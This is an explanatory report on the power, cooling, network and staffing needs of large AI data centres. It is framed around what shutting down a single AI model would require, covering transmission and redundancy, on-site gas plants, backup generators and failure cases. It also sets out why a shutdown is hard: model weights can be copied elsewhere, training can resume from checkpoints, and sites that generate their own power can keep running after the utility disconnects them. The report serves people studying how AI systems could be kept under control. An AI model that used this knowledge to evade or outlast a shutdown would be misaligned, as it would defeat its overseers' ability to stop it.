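# How large AI data centres depend on power, cooling and networks, and what it would take to shut one model down

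## What a large AI data centre needs in order to run

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses the chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Google and Amazon also use their own designs. The chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so a site needs constant power and cooling. It also needs network links, staff and spare parts.

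Shutting down one model means stopping all its computing so that it cannot restart without permission. This would require acting on the data centre's power, cooling or network connections, or on the software it runs. How well the popular idea of pulling the plug would work depends on which machines lose power and where else the model runs.

### From one chip to a campus

A GPU sits on a circuit board inside a server, which in current designs is a flat metal tray. The trays slide into a rack, a cabinet a little taller than a person. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a manual page for its GB200 rack, lists 18 trays with four GPUs each, for a total of 72 GPUs. Another nine trays hold switches that connect the GPUs to one another. This rack draws about 120 kW. Liquid flowing through metal plates cools the main chips, and fans cool the rest.

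That is a lot of power for one rack. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators of all kinds of data centre for their most common rack density, and the average answer was just over 11 kW. AI racks are also using more power with each generation. Lenovo lists 136 kW for the newer GB300 version of the 72-GPU rack (118 kW cooled by liquid, 18 kW by air), and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a cooling requirement of 227 kW per rack for the next generation.

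Racks stand in large rooms called data halls. In *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024) describe halls divided into pods of roughly 1.6 to 2.5 MW, each with its own transformers, backup generators and switchgear. A 2 MW pod could feed about 16 racks of 120 kW each. They estimate that one Microsoft design has 48 MW of computing equipment per building, in five halls. Several buildings make a campus. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, counts buildings as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner and are less than about 10 km apart.

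### Power, racks and chips

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kW, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Ontiveros and colleagues put the average load of an American home at about 1.2 kW, so 1 MW equals the average load of about 800 homes.

The IT load is the power that the computing equipment alone draws. The site also needs power for cooling and lighting, and to cover electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT load. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses another 0.2 MW for every megawatt of computing.

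Take a site with a 100 MW supply and a PUE of 1.2, and suppose that every rack holds AI chips:

- 100 MW ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83 MW of IT load
- 83,000 kW ÷ 120 kW per rack ≈ 690 racks
- 690 racks × 72 chips ≈ 50,000 chips

Both assumptions make the estimate too high. Some of the IT load always goes to storage, ordinary servers and network switches. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% to the AI servers' load for these, which brings the example down to about 44,000 chips. A PUE of 1.2 is also lower than most sites achieve. The average in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues is 1.52, though that counts a small old facility the same as a huge new one. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights the same answers by capacity and gets 1.36, with new large facilities routinely reporting 1.3 or lower. These are yearly averages, but peak PUE matters more for sizing the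 power supply because cooling works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

Crusoe, which built OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, designed each of the campus's eight buildings for up to 50,000 chips of the GB200 generation (Crusoe, 2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the IT power of each building at 103 MW, compared with 83 MW for the same number of chips in the example. Epoch AI's best estimate of total facility power is 147 MW per building. The rule of thumb that a 100 MW supply can run 50,000 chips is therefore optimistic, and a figure nearer 150 MW is realistic, at least in a hot place with air-cooled chillers.

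Scaled up tenfold, the example becomes a 1 GW site with about 833 MW of IT load, 6,900 racks and 500,000 chips. Sites of that size now exist. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis followed at about 946 MW, and Abilene at about 824 MW. The 1 GW example would come just ahead of Abilene. (The ranking counts IT power only. With a PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle would need more than 1.2 GW in all.)

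The order at the top is uncertain, because the top two are only 10% apart and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the sites are ranked by computing power instead, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 first and New Carlisle third. Actual consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. The figures also go out of date quickly, because the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI finds.

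A campus rarely corresponds to a single model. At Abilene, Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America Is One You've Probably Never Heard*, which draws on a tracker of all kinds of data centre, describes a 921 MW campus in Virginia where building permits name Meta in five buildings and Microsoft in four others. Operators can also divide a single facility among many users and jobs. Cutting the supply to a whole site would therefore often stop a lot of other work along with the model.

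### Training a model and running it

**Weights.** A finished model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model at Meta with two trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one or two ordinary disks. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, and switching off the building that produced the weights does not affect copies elsewhere.

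Training produces a model's weights, and it takes far more arithmetic than a single rack can do in a reasonable time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days. With 72 GPUs of the same type, training would have taken about 34 years. Developers therefore split the work among groups of chips. In each step, every group processes its own batch of text and calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. The groups then add their results together and all apply the same update before the next step begins. At Meta, a normal step takes about 20 seconds.

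Each training step needs results from every GPU, so the GPUs have to work in sync, and in the usual design one broken GPU can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in those 54 days, about one every three hours. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes to recover from each, which leaves 44% of the time for useful work. They propose dividing the run into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that a failure takes one group offline while the others continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, and they calculate that useful time rises to 80%. Their evidence that the method preserves the model's quality is weaker, because they extrapolated it from runs on 256 GPUs. Engineers are increasingly designing training runs to continue after losing some of their hardware.

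A **checkpoint** is a saved state of a training run, from which the run can restart. It contains the weights so far and the training software's running records, which take up several times as much space as the weights, so a checkpoint often amounts to terabytes. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example of the usual interval between saves, at which a sudden stop loses at most half an hour of work. Their own system at ByteDance saves at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%, and keeps backup copies on other machines in the cluster. *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance, calls saving and resuming the fundamental mechanism for recovery and lists deliberate human interventions among the ordinary reasons for using it. ByteDance's engineers made 9,582 such manual restarts in three months. Stopping a training run is therefore routine, and it is harder to make sure that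 nobody resumes it from the last checkpoint.

Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for users. The model's weights stay fixed. The chips take in a request, calculate an answer and go on to the next request. Requests from different users are independent, so thousands of chips in different places can serve the same model without exchanging data.

A **replica** is one running copy of a model that can answer requests on its own. (In papers on training, including the one by Salpekar and colleagues, the word means a group of GPUs within a single training run.) A replica needs few chips, because the main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights. Supermicro lists 331 terabytes of GPU memory across 1,152 chips, or about 287 gigabytes per chip, so a model with two trillion one-byte weights would just fit on seven. Operators generally use more than the minimum, to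 increase speed and to leave memory for conversations in progress. But even if each replica took a full rack of 72 chips, the 100 MW site in the example could hold about 690 replicas, and any one of them could keep the model running.

### Which input, and for how long

A data centre's dependence on its supplies can be described by which inputs the computing needs and how long it can continue after each one stops. For example, a site can depend completely on the electricity grid and still run for a day after losing grid power. The table gives typical time scales.

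| Input that stops | What happens | Typical time scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid electricity, first moments | An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over from batteries | Under 10 milliseconds |
| Grid electricity, batteries only | Batteries carry the load | 5–10 minutes |
| Grid electricity, with generators | Generators start, then run on stored fuel | About 60 seconds to start; 24–48 hours of fuel |
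| Heat removal | Chips overheat, slow down and switch off | Seconds to minutes |
| Links between chips in a training run | The run stalls | Within one step, about 20 seconds |
| Links to the outside world | Users lose the service; the chips keep running | Immediate for users; no fixed limit for computing |
| Staff and spare parts | Broken machines stay out of service | Hours to days |

The electrical figures come from Ontiveros and colleagues and describe conventional large data centres as of 2024. They may overstate the backup power at the biggest AI sites, where capacity is increasingly often well below peak demand, according to Epoch AI. The row on heat is a rough estimate based on one rack's output of 120 kW, which would warm 100 litres of standing water by 10 °C in about 35 seconds.

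Power is the supply that most often fails. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 56% of operators who had suffered a damaging outage named power as the primary cause, though only 85 people answered that question. They were mostly describing faults in their own equipment, since the survey does not count a grid failure as a cause.

A training run that loses a network link stops making progress, but its chips stay on, and Wan and colleagues report that the software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before it declares a failure. Cutting a site off from the internet would immediately end its service to users, but a training run with its data on site could continue, and every replica would still have its weights loaded.

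The estimate for staff and spare parts is the least precise in the table. With a failure every 18 minutes, a training run on 100,000 GPUs would have about 80 failures a day. Software clears many of these by restarting a machine or swapping in a standby, but some need people. Engineers at ByteDance took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one stalled job by hand, and finding one set of faulty GPUs took over eight hours of testing. Without staff, a large training run would probably stop within days, when software could not clear a fault or the standby machines ran out. A fleet of serving replicas would last longer, because each breakdown would remove only the replica it hit.

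## Utility feeds and on-site power plants

Most large data centres take their electricity from the public grid through one or more utility feeds, each a separate supply line to the site. A growing number of AI companies are also building power plants next to their data centres. If the utility disconnects a site with its own plant, the site may lose all, some or none of its power.

### From the transmission line to the rack

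Electrical power is voltage multiplied by current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. That reduces waste, because the power a wire loses as heat is proportional to the square of the current. If a campus sent power to its buildings at 415 volts, the level that data halls use, instead of 33,000 volts (33 kV), the current would be about 80 times larger and the same wire would waste about 6,300 times as much power.

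High voltage also needs more insulation and is dangerous near people, so the voltage comes down in steps. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, a campus that needs more than 100 MW normally sits near a transmission line running at 138, 230 or 345 kV. The line ends at a substation, a yard of transformers and switches that is often on the campus. If there is no suitable substation, the operator builds one or pays the utility to build it.

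A transformer consists of two copper coils on a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil creates a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the second. The ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of their voltages. Substation transformers typically handle 50 to 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and here one MVA is within about 5% of a megawatt. At a 150 MW campus, the transformers together might take in about 350 amps at 230 kV and send out about 2,500 amps at 33 kV.

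Medium-voltage switchgear, a set of metal cabinets with meters, switches and circuit breakers, then divides the power among the data halls. A breaker opens automatically when the current gets too high, and staff can also open it on purpose. Cables run from the switchgear to a smaller transformer close to the racks, which lowers the voltage to 415 volts for one pod. The current there is 4,000 to 5,000 amps, so the last cables have to be short.

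After this transformer, one branch of the supply runs the cooling equipment, and the other passes through a battery-backed UPS and then distribution units to the racks. Power supplies in the rack convert the power to direct current at about 50 volts, and regulators next to each chip bring the voltage down to around one volt.

| Equipment | Voltage it delivers | What depends on one unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
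| Transmission line | 138–345 kV | Up to the whole campus |
| Substation transformer | 11–33 kV | 50–100 MW, or tens of thousands of chips |
| Transformer near the data hall | 415 V | One pod of about 2 MW, or some 1,150 chips |
| Power supplies in the rack | About 50 V | One rack, 72 chips |
| Regulator on the circuit board | About 1 V | One chip |

Operators can cut the power at several of these levels, so they can switch off a single pod while the rest of the campus runs. But one model's work may be spread over several pods that also run other jobs. To know which breakers to open, staff would need the records of the software that assigns jobs to machines.

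### Spare equipment and the tiers

Engineers use N for the number of units the load needs. A site that needs ten transformers and has ten is at N. It is at N+1 with eleven and 2N with twenty.

If each transformer is out of action 0.1% of the time and failures are independent, a site with ten transformers is missing at least one for about 87 hours a year, which leaves it at least a tenth short of full power. With an eleventh, the site falls short only when two are out at once, or about 29 minutes a year. Twenty transformers arranged in ten pairs cut this to about 5 minutes. The first spare provides most of the benefit, which is why N+1 is so common for expensive equipment. The 150 MW campus could run on two substation transformers of 80 MVA each, and a third would make it N+1. All three would then share the load at about two-thirds of their rating, so a defect in a new unit would show up early.

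2N's main advantage is that it can duplicate the whole path, including the cables and switchgear that eleven transformers might still share. Staff can then switch off one path and work on it while the other carries the load.

The Uptime Institute sorts data centres into four tiers on this basis, and an American standard, ANSI/TIA-942, has similar ratings from 1 to 4. Tier I has no spare equipment. Tier II has some spare units but only one path to the racks. At Tier III, staff can take any unit out of service for maintenance without stopping the computers. At Tier IV, the computers also keep running through an unplanned fault. Ontiveros and colleagues say that large facilities are most often built to the third level, typically with N+1 transformers and generators and 2N UPS and distribution units.

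A data centre's Uptime Institute tier indicates little about its grid connection. The institute's rules count the site's own generators as the dependable source of power and a grid outage as a normal event, so a site can reach a high tier with a single utility feed.

A 2N supply lets an electrician isolate one power path without stopping the computers. Deliberately switching off a pod with this supply therefore requires opening the breakers on both paths.

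### What a second feed buys

A utility feed that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year (8,760 hours × 0.001). If a site has a second feed of the same quality and the two fail independently, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the time, which is about 32 seconds a year.

That is an average over a very long period. If a typical outage lasts four hours, 32 seconds a year means one double outage of about two hours every 230 years.

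The weak point in this calculation is independence. A common cause is one event that disables several supposedly independent supplies at once. Let *u* be the fraction of time that one feed is unavailable, and β the share of this that comes from common causes. The fraction of time that both feeds are down is then:

β*u* + ((1 − β)*u*)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. With *u* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 53 minutes a year without either feed. If each outage lasts four hours, the site would lose both feeds about once every four and a half years instead of once every 230.

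| Share of failures with a common cause | Both feeds down, per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 4.4 hours |
| All | 8.8 hours |

These inputs are examples, and real values vary from place to place. In this example, money is better spent on reducing shared failures than on adding a third feed. With a tenth of failures shared, nearly all of the 53 minutes comes from the formula's first term, which covers shared failures. Halving the shared portion would save about 26 minutes a year, while a third feed exposed to the same events would save only about 25 seconds.

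Feeds can fail together for many ordinary reasons. Two lines may start at the same substation or share part of their route. Even if they don't, they usually belong to the same regional grid, and one storm or heatwave can affect both. The equipment on each may come from the same manufacturer, with the same software and the same wrong setting. A site may also have outgrown its feeds. If each of two feeds is running at 60% of its capacity, neither can carry the whole load when the other fails.

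In most places, both lines also belong to one utility, which can disconnect them. A second feed therefore protects a site well against a broken cable but hardly at all against a decision by the utility. If the utility cuts both feeds, diesel generators can keep the site running for a day or two on stored fuel, and an on-site power plant can do so for much longer.

### Why operators build their own power plants

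Developers build on-site power plants mainly because utilities take too long to connect them. According to the trade magazine POWER, developers expect power within one or two years, but utilities typically tell them to wait three to five. Connecting a data centre often requires new transmission lines or substations, as Anthropic notes in a pledge to pay for the grid upgrades that its own sites need. POWER also counts more than 12,000 power plant and storage projects in the United States waiting for a grid connection, with 1,570 GW of generating capacity. This long queue of new supply makes it harder for a utility to promise power to a new customer.

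Equipment is also scarce. Manufacturers generally build substation transformers to order, and few producers make the special steel for their cores. Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait at more than a year in 2024. Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus that transformers, turbines, generators and substations can all take years to obtain, according to the Italian technology site TuttoTech in *Anthropic, 3,4 miliardi per 1,7 GW di generatori a gas* (2026).

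Companies that build a plant on site can still face a long wait for equipment. POWER puts the usual wait for a gas turbine at two to four years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* puts the average American delivery time at six years, with worldwide orders above 100 GW and manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW. If the six-year figure is right, a new order for a large turbine now takes longer than a grid connection. This explains why companies are buying other buyers' places in the queue, second-hand machines and smaller engines.

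The research firm Cleanview counted 46 American projects to build private power plants for data centres, 90% of them announced in 2025. *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that these projects account for 30% of all planned data-centre capacity in the country. The count draws on permits and company filings, so it is better evidence than a survey of intentions, but many of the plants do not exist yet.

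### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries

A **gas turbine** compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades. Turbines at AI sites range from 2.5 MW to about 50 MW. Several are adapted jet engines, and some come on trailers, so a company can install them quickly, but these faster options are less efficient. Because better machines are hard to get, some developers settle for simpler turbines that burn more fuel and pollute more, according to Infobae's *Anthropic admite que depende del gas natural para alimentar sus centros* (2026).

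A **gas engine** has pistons, like a car engine, and is often easier to obtain than a turbine. The Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä is supplying 15 engines of about 19 MW each, 282 MW in total, to a data centre project in Ohio, according to POWER, which does not name the project's owner. Meta plans to use much smaller engines in Texas, where more than 800 generators will produce a total of 366 MW. The National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze* reports that one manufacturer claims about 54% efficiency for engines that also recover waste heat, roughly nine-tenths of the efficiency of modern turbines.

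**Fuel cells** produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They come in small modules that an operator can add one at a time. In a survey by Bloom Energy, 27% of data centres were expected to rely entirely on on-site power by 2030. That figure deserves some caution because the company sells fuel cells.

**Batteries** store power but do not generate it. At a site with its own plant, they absorb sudden changes in the computing load, which engines and turbines follow more slowly, and supply power while a spare generator starts. Cleanview finds that almost all the equipment companies are installing runs on gas, even where their announcements emphasise nuclear, hydrogen or renewable power.

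### With the grid or without it

Most of the projects in Cleanview's count keep a grid connection, although people often call all of these sites "off-grid". In the connected projects, usually called "behind the meter", the plant supplies the data centre directly and the site can also draw on the grid.

The two gas plants for Meta's Socrates project in Ohio are to produce 400 MW for a data centre that will consume 1 GW, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*. At full load they could cover 40% of the demand, and the rest would presumably come from the grid.

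At OpenAI's Abilene campus, the proportion could be higher. Tom's Hardware reports that Crusoe has acquired 29 turbines of 34 MW each, or 986 MW in total. If all of them go to Abilene, they could supply about 84% of the peak demand Epoch AI estimates for the campus. Since a campus rarely runs at its peak, they would often be enough to power the whole site.

The Kilby project in west Texas is a planned 2.67 GW gas plant next to a Microsoft data centre. Argus Media reports that the plant will begin operating with no connection to the local grid. Chevron is developing it with Joulent and will sell the electricity to the data centre under a 20-year contract. An investor in the project told Argus Media that ordering the turbines and high-voltage equipment early was critical to getting the deal.

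A site without a grid connection needs many more spare generators, because nothing else can fill in for a broken one. Take engines like those in Ohio and suppose that the load needs 14 of them. Suppose also that each engine is unavailable 5% of the time, for repairs or maintenance, independently of the others. The site is then short of power for:

- about 1,500 hours a year with 15 engines (N+1)
- about 77 hours with 17
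- about 2 hours with 19

The single utility feed in the earlier example was down for 8.8 hours a year. To do better, this site would need five spare engines, or 36% more than the load requires. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since operators can schedule maintenance for periods of low demand and engines do not all need it at once. But it suggests why a company with its own power plant might still want a grid connection, if only as a reserve.

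### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

The best-documented case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before the grid could supply all the power it wanted. *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), a complaint to the Shelby County Health Department, lists four 16 MW gas turbines and at least 14 of 2.5 MW, about 100 MW in total. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported that xAI had also built a gas main to feed the turbines, and described them as a temporary measure until the local grid could take over.

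The turbines had no air permits. The health department considered them exempt because they were temporary, and its side said at a later hearing that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told it they were, the Tri-State Defender reports. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that opposed the turbines, called this a misreading of the Clean Air Act. *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid* mentions an EPA ruling that xAI was using its turbines illegally.

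In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines. *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki that quotes from the permit, gives the model as the Solar SMT-130. If each has the same capacity as the 16 MW machines in the 2024 complaint, the total is 240 MW.

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, calls them a secondary emergency backup, but the NAACP points out that the permit would let xAI run them 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Both can be true, because a company may run a plant much less than its permit allows. The permitted use matters more for a shutdown, because a plant that may run all year could keep a large part of the site going after the utility had disconnected it.

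xAI put the gas turbines for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In March 2026, Mississippi approved a permanent plant there with 41 turbines, and a spokesperson said the draft permit met all legal and technical requirements (HNGN, *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven*, 2026). By then xAI had been running more than a dozen temporary turbines at the site for months. In July, the regulator's emails showed that the company had installed 59 turbines without permits (Stanciuc, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, 2026). Later that month, the company agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026).

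Mississippi's permit board upheld the permanent plant's permit against a challenge after a two-day hearing in November 2026, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, Mississippi Free Press, 2026). Tom's Hardware also reports eight converted jet turbines at an xAI site in Mississippi, with a combined output of up to 400 MW.

The turbines ran without a permit in both cities. Air permits therefore look like a slow way to stop an existing plant, at least where local officials support it.

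Environmental opposition and regulatory setbacks can matter more before a plant is built. Oracle and OpenAI planned to run a campus in New Mexico on large gas generators. In September 2026, Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events beyond a company's control, after environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had complicated its efforts to secure power for the campus, Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*.

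### Anthropic's generators

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators, including the engineering and construction to install them. The seller was OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier that had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier and lacked the money to complete the purchase.

The National Law Review's account indicates that the machines are piston engines, although many headlines called them turbines. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the original report, also describes gas engines and calls the deal the largest known single purchase of generating equipment by an AI developer.

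The evidence for the deal is fairly good but indirect. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify its report, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. Neither company commented. However, the investment bank Piper Sandler announced on its website that it had advised OnePWR on a $3.4 billion sale to "a frontier AI lab", according to Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI*. That confirms the seller and the price but does not name the buyer. The reports do not give a location for the generators, according to The News International's *Anthropic secures major generator deal for AI data centers*, and the National Law Review expects delivery within two years. None of this capacity is known to be supplying a data centre yet.

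The price works out at $2 million per megawatt, which is low compared with the cost of computing. Anthropic has also reportedly agreed to pay $45 billion over six years to rent 460 MW at a West Virginia campus with its own power plant (The Energy Mag, *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*). At the OnePWR price, generators for 460 MW would cost about $0.9 billion, or 2% of that contract. Because the chips are so expensive, a company loses far more by leaving them idle for a year than by overpaying for generators.

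Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, is firmer evidence that the company depends on such plants. In it, Anthropic says that in some regions its contracted data centres rely on dedicated on-site gas plants, according to SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu*, a Czech summary. Companies must disclose such risks to investors and have little reason to invent them.

### What changes when a site makes its own power

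A site powered by its own gas plant depends on a continuous supply of gas. Diesel for backup generators is stored in tanks on site, but natural gas normally arrives through a pipeline as the plant burns it. If the gas stops, the generators stop soon afterwards unless they can switch to a stored fuel. If 15 engines share one pipeline, a pipeline failure can stop all of them, and adding engines to the same pipeline does not help. The grid and the gas supply can also fail together, because some of the equipment that produces gas and pumps it through pipelines runs on grid electricity.

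Anthropic warns in its prospectus that competition from other companies planning similar plants "could drive up the price of natural gas," as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic says it will be burning lots of natural gas*. It also warns that developers may delay or abandon planned sites if they can't secure fuel and pipeline capacity.

A site that generates its own power must also maintain the equipment. Turbine blades work in very hot gas and wear out, and Tom's Hardware reports that manufacturers need 60 to 90 weeks to make some of them. If replacements take as long as parts for new machines, a site without spare blades could lose a turbine for more than a year. SpaceX is reducing its dependence on outside suppliers. It has started to make blades itself, and in July 2026 it bought APR Energy, whose trailer-mounted generators can produce more than 1 GW.

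On-site power also changes who can stop the site. Texas can limit or disconnect large electricity users in an emergency, as Anthropic's prospectus notes, but this removes only the power the grid supplies. A site like Socrates would still have 400 MW, which by the earlier rule of thumb is enough for about 2,800 racks of AI chips, each of which could hold at least one replica of a large model. The operator would have to choose which work to drop, and could keep a particular model running by dropping everything else.

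This assumes that the plant can run by itself. A generator connected to the grid normally relies on the grid to keep its frequency steady. It needs additional controls to keep the frequency steady alone, which engineers call running in island mode. A plant without these controls would shut down when it was disconnected from the grid. Operators build these plants partly to protect themselves against grid failures, so it would be unwise to count on the controls being absent.

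At a site like Kilby the utility has nothing to disconnect. To cut the power, somebody would have to shut down the generators, open the site's own breakers or stop the gas. The plant at Kilby belongs to a different company from Microsoft, which uses the computers, so Microsoft would not be the only party able to switch it off. If an AI company owns the generators as well, the gas supplier and the pipeline company may be the only outsiders who can interrupt the supply. Protection from outside interruptions is part of the appeal of owning a plant. TechRadar's *Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on natural gas turbines* quotes a banker who says companies believe that owning some of their power infrastructure protects them from "disruptions beyond their control", which would include a disconnection by the utility.

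## Batteries and backup generators

When a conventional data centre loses grid power, whether because of a storm or an official order, batteries keep its computers running for the first few minutes and diesel generators for the next day or two. But backup systems sometimes fail, and one of the largest AI sites has no backup power for its AI chips.

### The first minute of a grid failure

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the grid and the racks. A traditional UPS consists of a bank of batteries, a rectifier that also charges them, and an inverter, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Know the electrical, power components in a data center*. In the most common design, all the racks' power passes through the UPS. The rectifier converts alternating current to direct current, which keeps the batteries charged, and the inverter converts it back. When the grid fails, the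 rectifier stops, but the batteries are already connected to the inverter, so power to the racks isn't interrupted. Some operators save energy by letting grid power bypass these conversions. If the grid fails, their UPS takes a few milliseconds to switch to the batteries, and the computers run on the charge stored in their own power supplies in the meantime.

*How a UPS and backup generator work together to maintain uptime*, a guide from the generator maker Rehlko, describes how an automatic transfer switch senses the loss of grid power and signals the generator to start. At a large site, a central controller may do this for a whole bank of generators.

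Each generator is a diesel engine that turns an alternator. A starter motor with its own batteries cranks the engine, which then speeds up until the alternator's output matches the grid's frequency of 50 or 60 cycles per second. IEEE's *Data Center Power* gives a startup time of 10 to 30 seconds.

Generators that share a load also have to synchronise, meaning their voltages must rise and fall together. Two machines connected out of step would drive damaging currents through each other. A controller adjusts each engine's speed until its output lines up with the others', then closes a breaker to connect it. This is one reason a site may take about a minute to switch to generator power even if every engine starts in under 30 seconds.

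The transfer switch then disconnects the site from the grid and connects it to the generators. It has to disconnect the grid first, or the generators would feed power into the dead lines outside, where repair crews may be working. The generators usually take on the load in steps, since a sudden full load could stall the engines.

Switching back to the grid takes longer than switching to the generators, because the transfer switch waits until grid power has been steady for some time, often several minutes, before it moves the load. Some sites briefly disconnect from both sources during the change and run on the UPS.

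A site can also go through this sequence while the grid is still working. If the voltage dips several times in a row, the UPS may disconnect from the grid and transfer the load to the generators, according to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025).

Five minutes of battery power is several times what a generator normally needs to start. The extra time allows a second attempt if the first fails. If the second fails too, the software still has time to save a training run before the power goes out.

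### How the sequence fails

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a survey of operators in which 39% named UPS failure as one of the most common causes of their power-related outages, 34% named transfer switch failure and 28% named generator failure. The question had 129 answers and let people choose up to three causes, so the results roughly indicate which equipment fails, but not how often.

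UPS failures often start with the batteries. They lose capacity with age, and one bad cell can disable every cell connected in series with it. These faults may stay hidden until the batteries have to carry a real load. TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* describes how a Google site in Columbus, Ohio, lost grid power in March 2025 and its UPS then failed as well. The disruption lasted six hours and ten minutes.

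Batteries can also catch fire. Major data centre fires have gradually become more frequent, and Donnellan and colleagues call lithium-ion UPS batteries a clear contributing factor. They add that the rise may partly reflect the number of new data centres.

The more generators a site has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to start. A 100 MW site needs 50 generators of 2 MW each. If each has a 1% chance of failing to start, independently of the others, all 50 start only 61% of the time. With two spares that can replace any of the others, the site gets full power 98% of the time. Spare transformers provide the same benefit, and both calculations assume that failures are independent.

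That assumption failed during an outage at a Google data centre in the UK. Google Cloud (2026) describes a site with two main utility feeds, a standby feed, duplicate power paths to every critical load and a central bank of generators. On 20 October 2026, one main feed was out of service for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. The generators received no start signal because their controller still detected voltage on the outside end of the disconnected feed. A backup controller ran the same logic, so it failed in the same way.

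The batteries lasted about seven minutes. None of the generators received the signal, so having more of them would not have helped. Staff needed an hour to restore power from the standby feed, and most customers' machines took another five hours to come back. Part of the delay arose because engineers had to check that storage devices, which had lost power without warning, were safe to use again. Google has corrected the controllers' settings, and staff now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift.

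Maintenance had already weakened the site before the cable failed. It also weakened a site used by Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing. In March 2026, Nebius' power provider was doing planned work while the site ran on a temporary power arrangement. The work caused an outage across several racks and then unannounced interruptions over the next few hours, according to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026).

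Cooling systems need backup power too. In July 2026, a 3-millisecond voltage drop at a site in the Netherlands led to a cooling failure and disrupted some Google Cloud services for almost 15 hours (Google Cloud, 2026).

Regular testing catches many of these faults, but only if it covers the whole sequence. An engineer quoted in ABB's *Improving performance of backup generators* points out that starting a generator with a switch is different from starting it in an outage, when sensors, controls and transfer equipment must also work. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 89% of operators who had suffered a damaging outage, whether or not power was the cause, said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

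With equipment in short supply, some owners are buying second-hand or turning to suppliers with no track record in data centres. Donnellan and colleagues report that this is believed to have contributed to several failures.

### How long the fuel lasts

A litre of diesel contains about 10 kWh of energy, and a large generator converts a little over a third of that into electricity. Each kWh of electricity therefore takes about 0.27 litres. For a site that draws 100 MW in total:

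- 100,000 kW × 0.27 litres per kWh = 27,000 litres an hour
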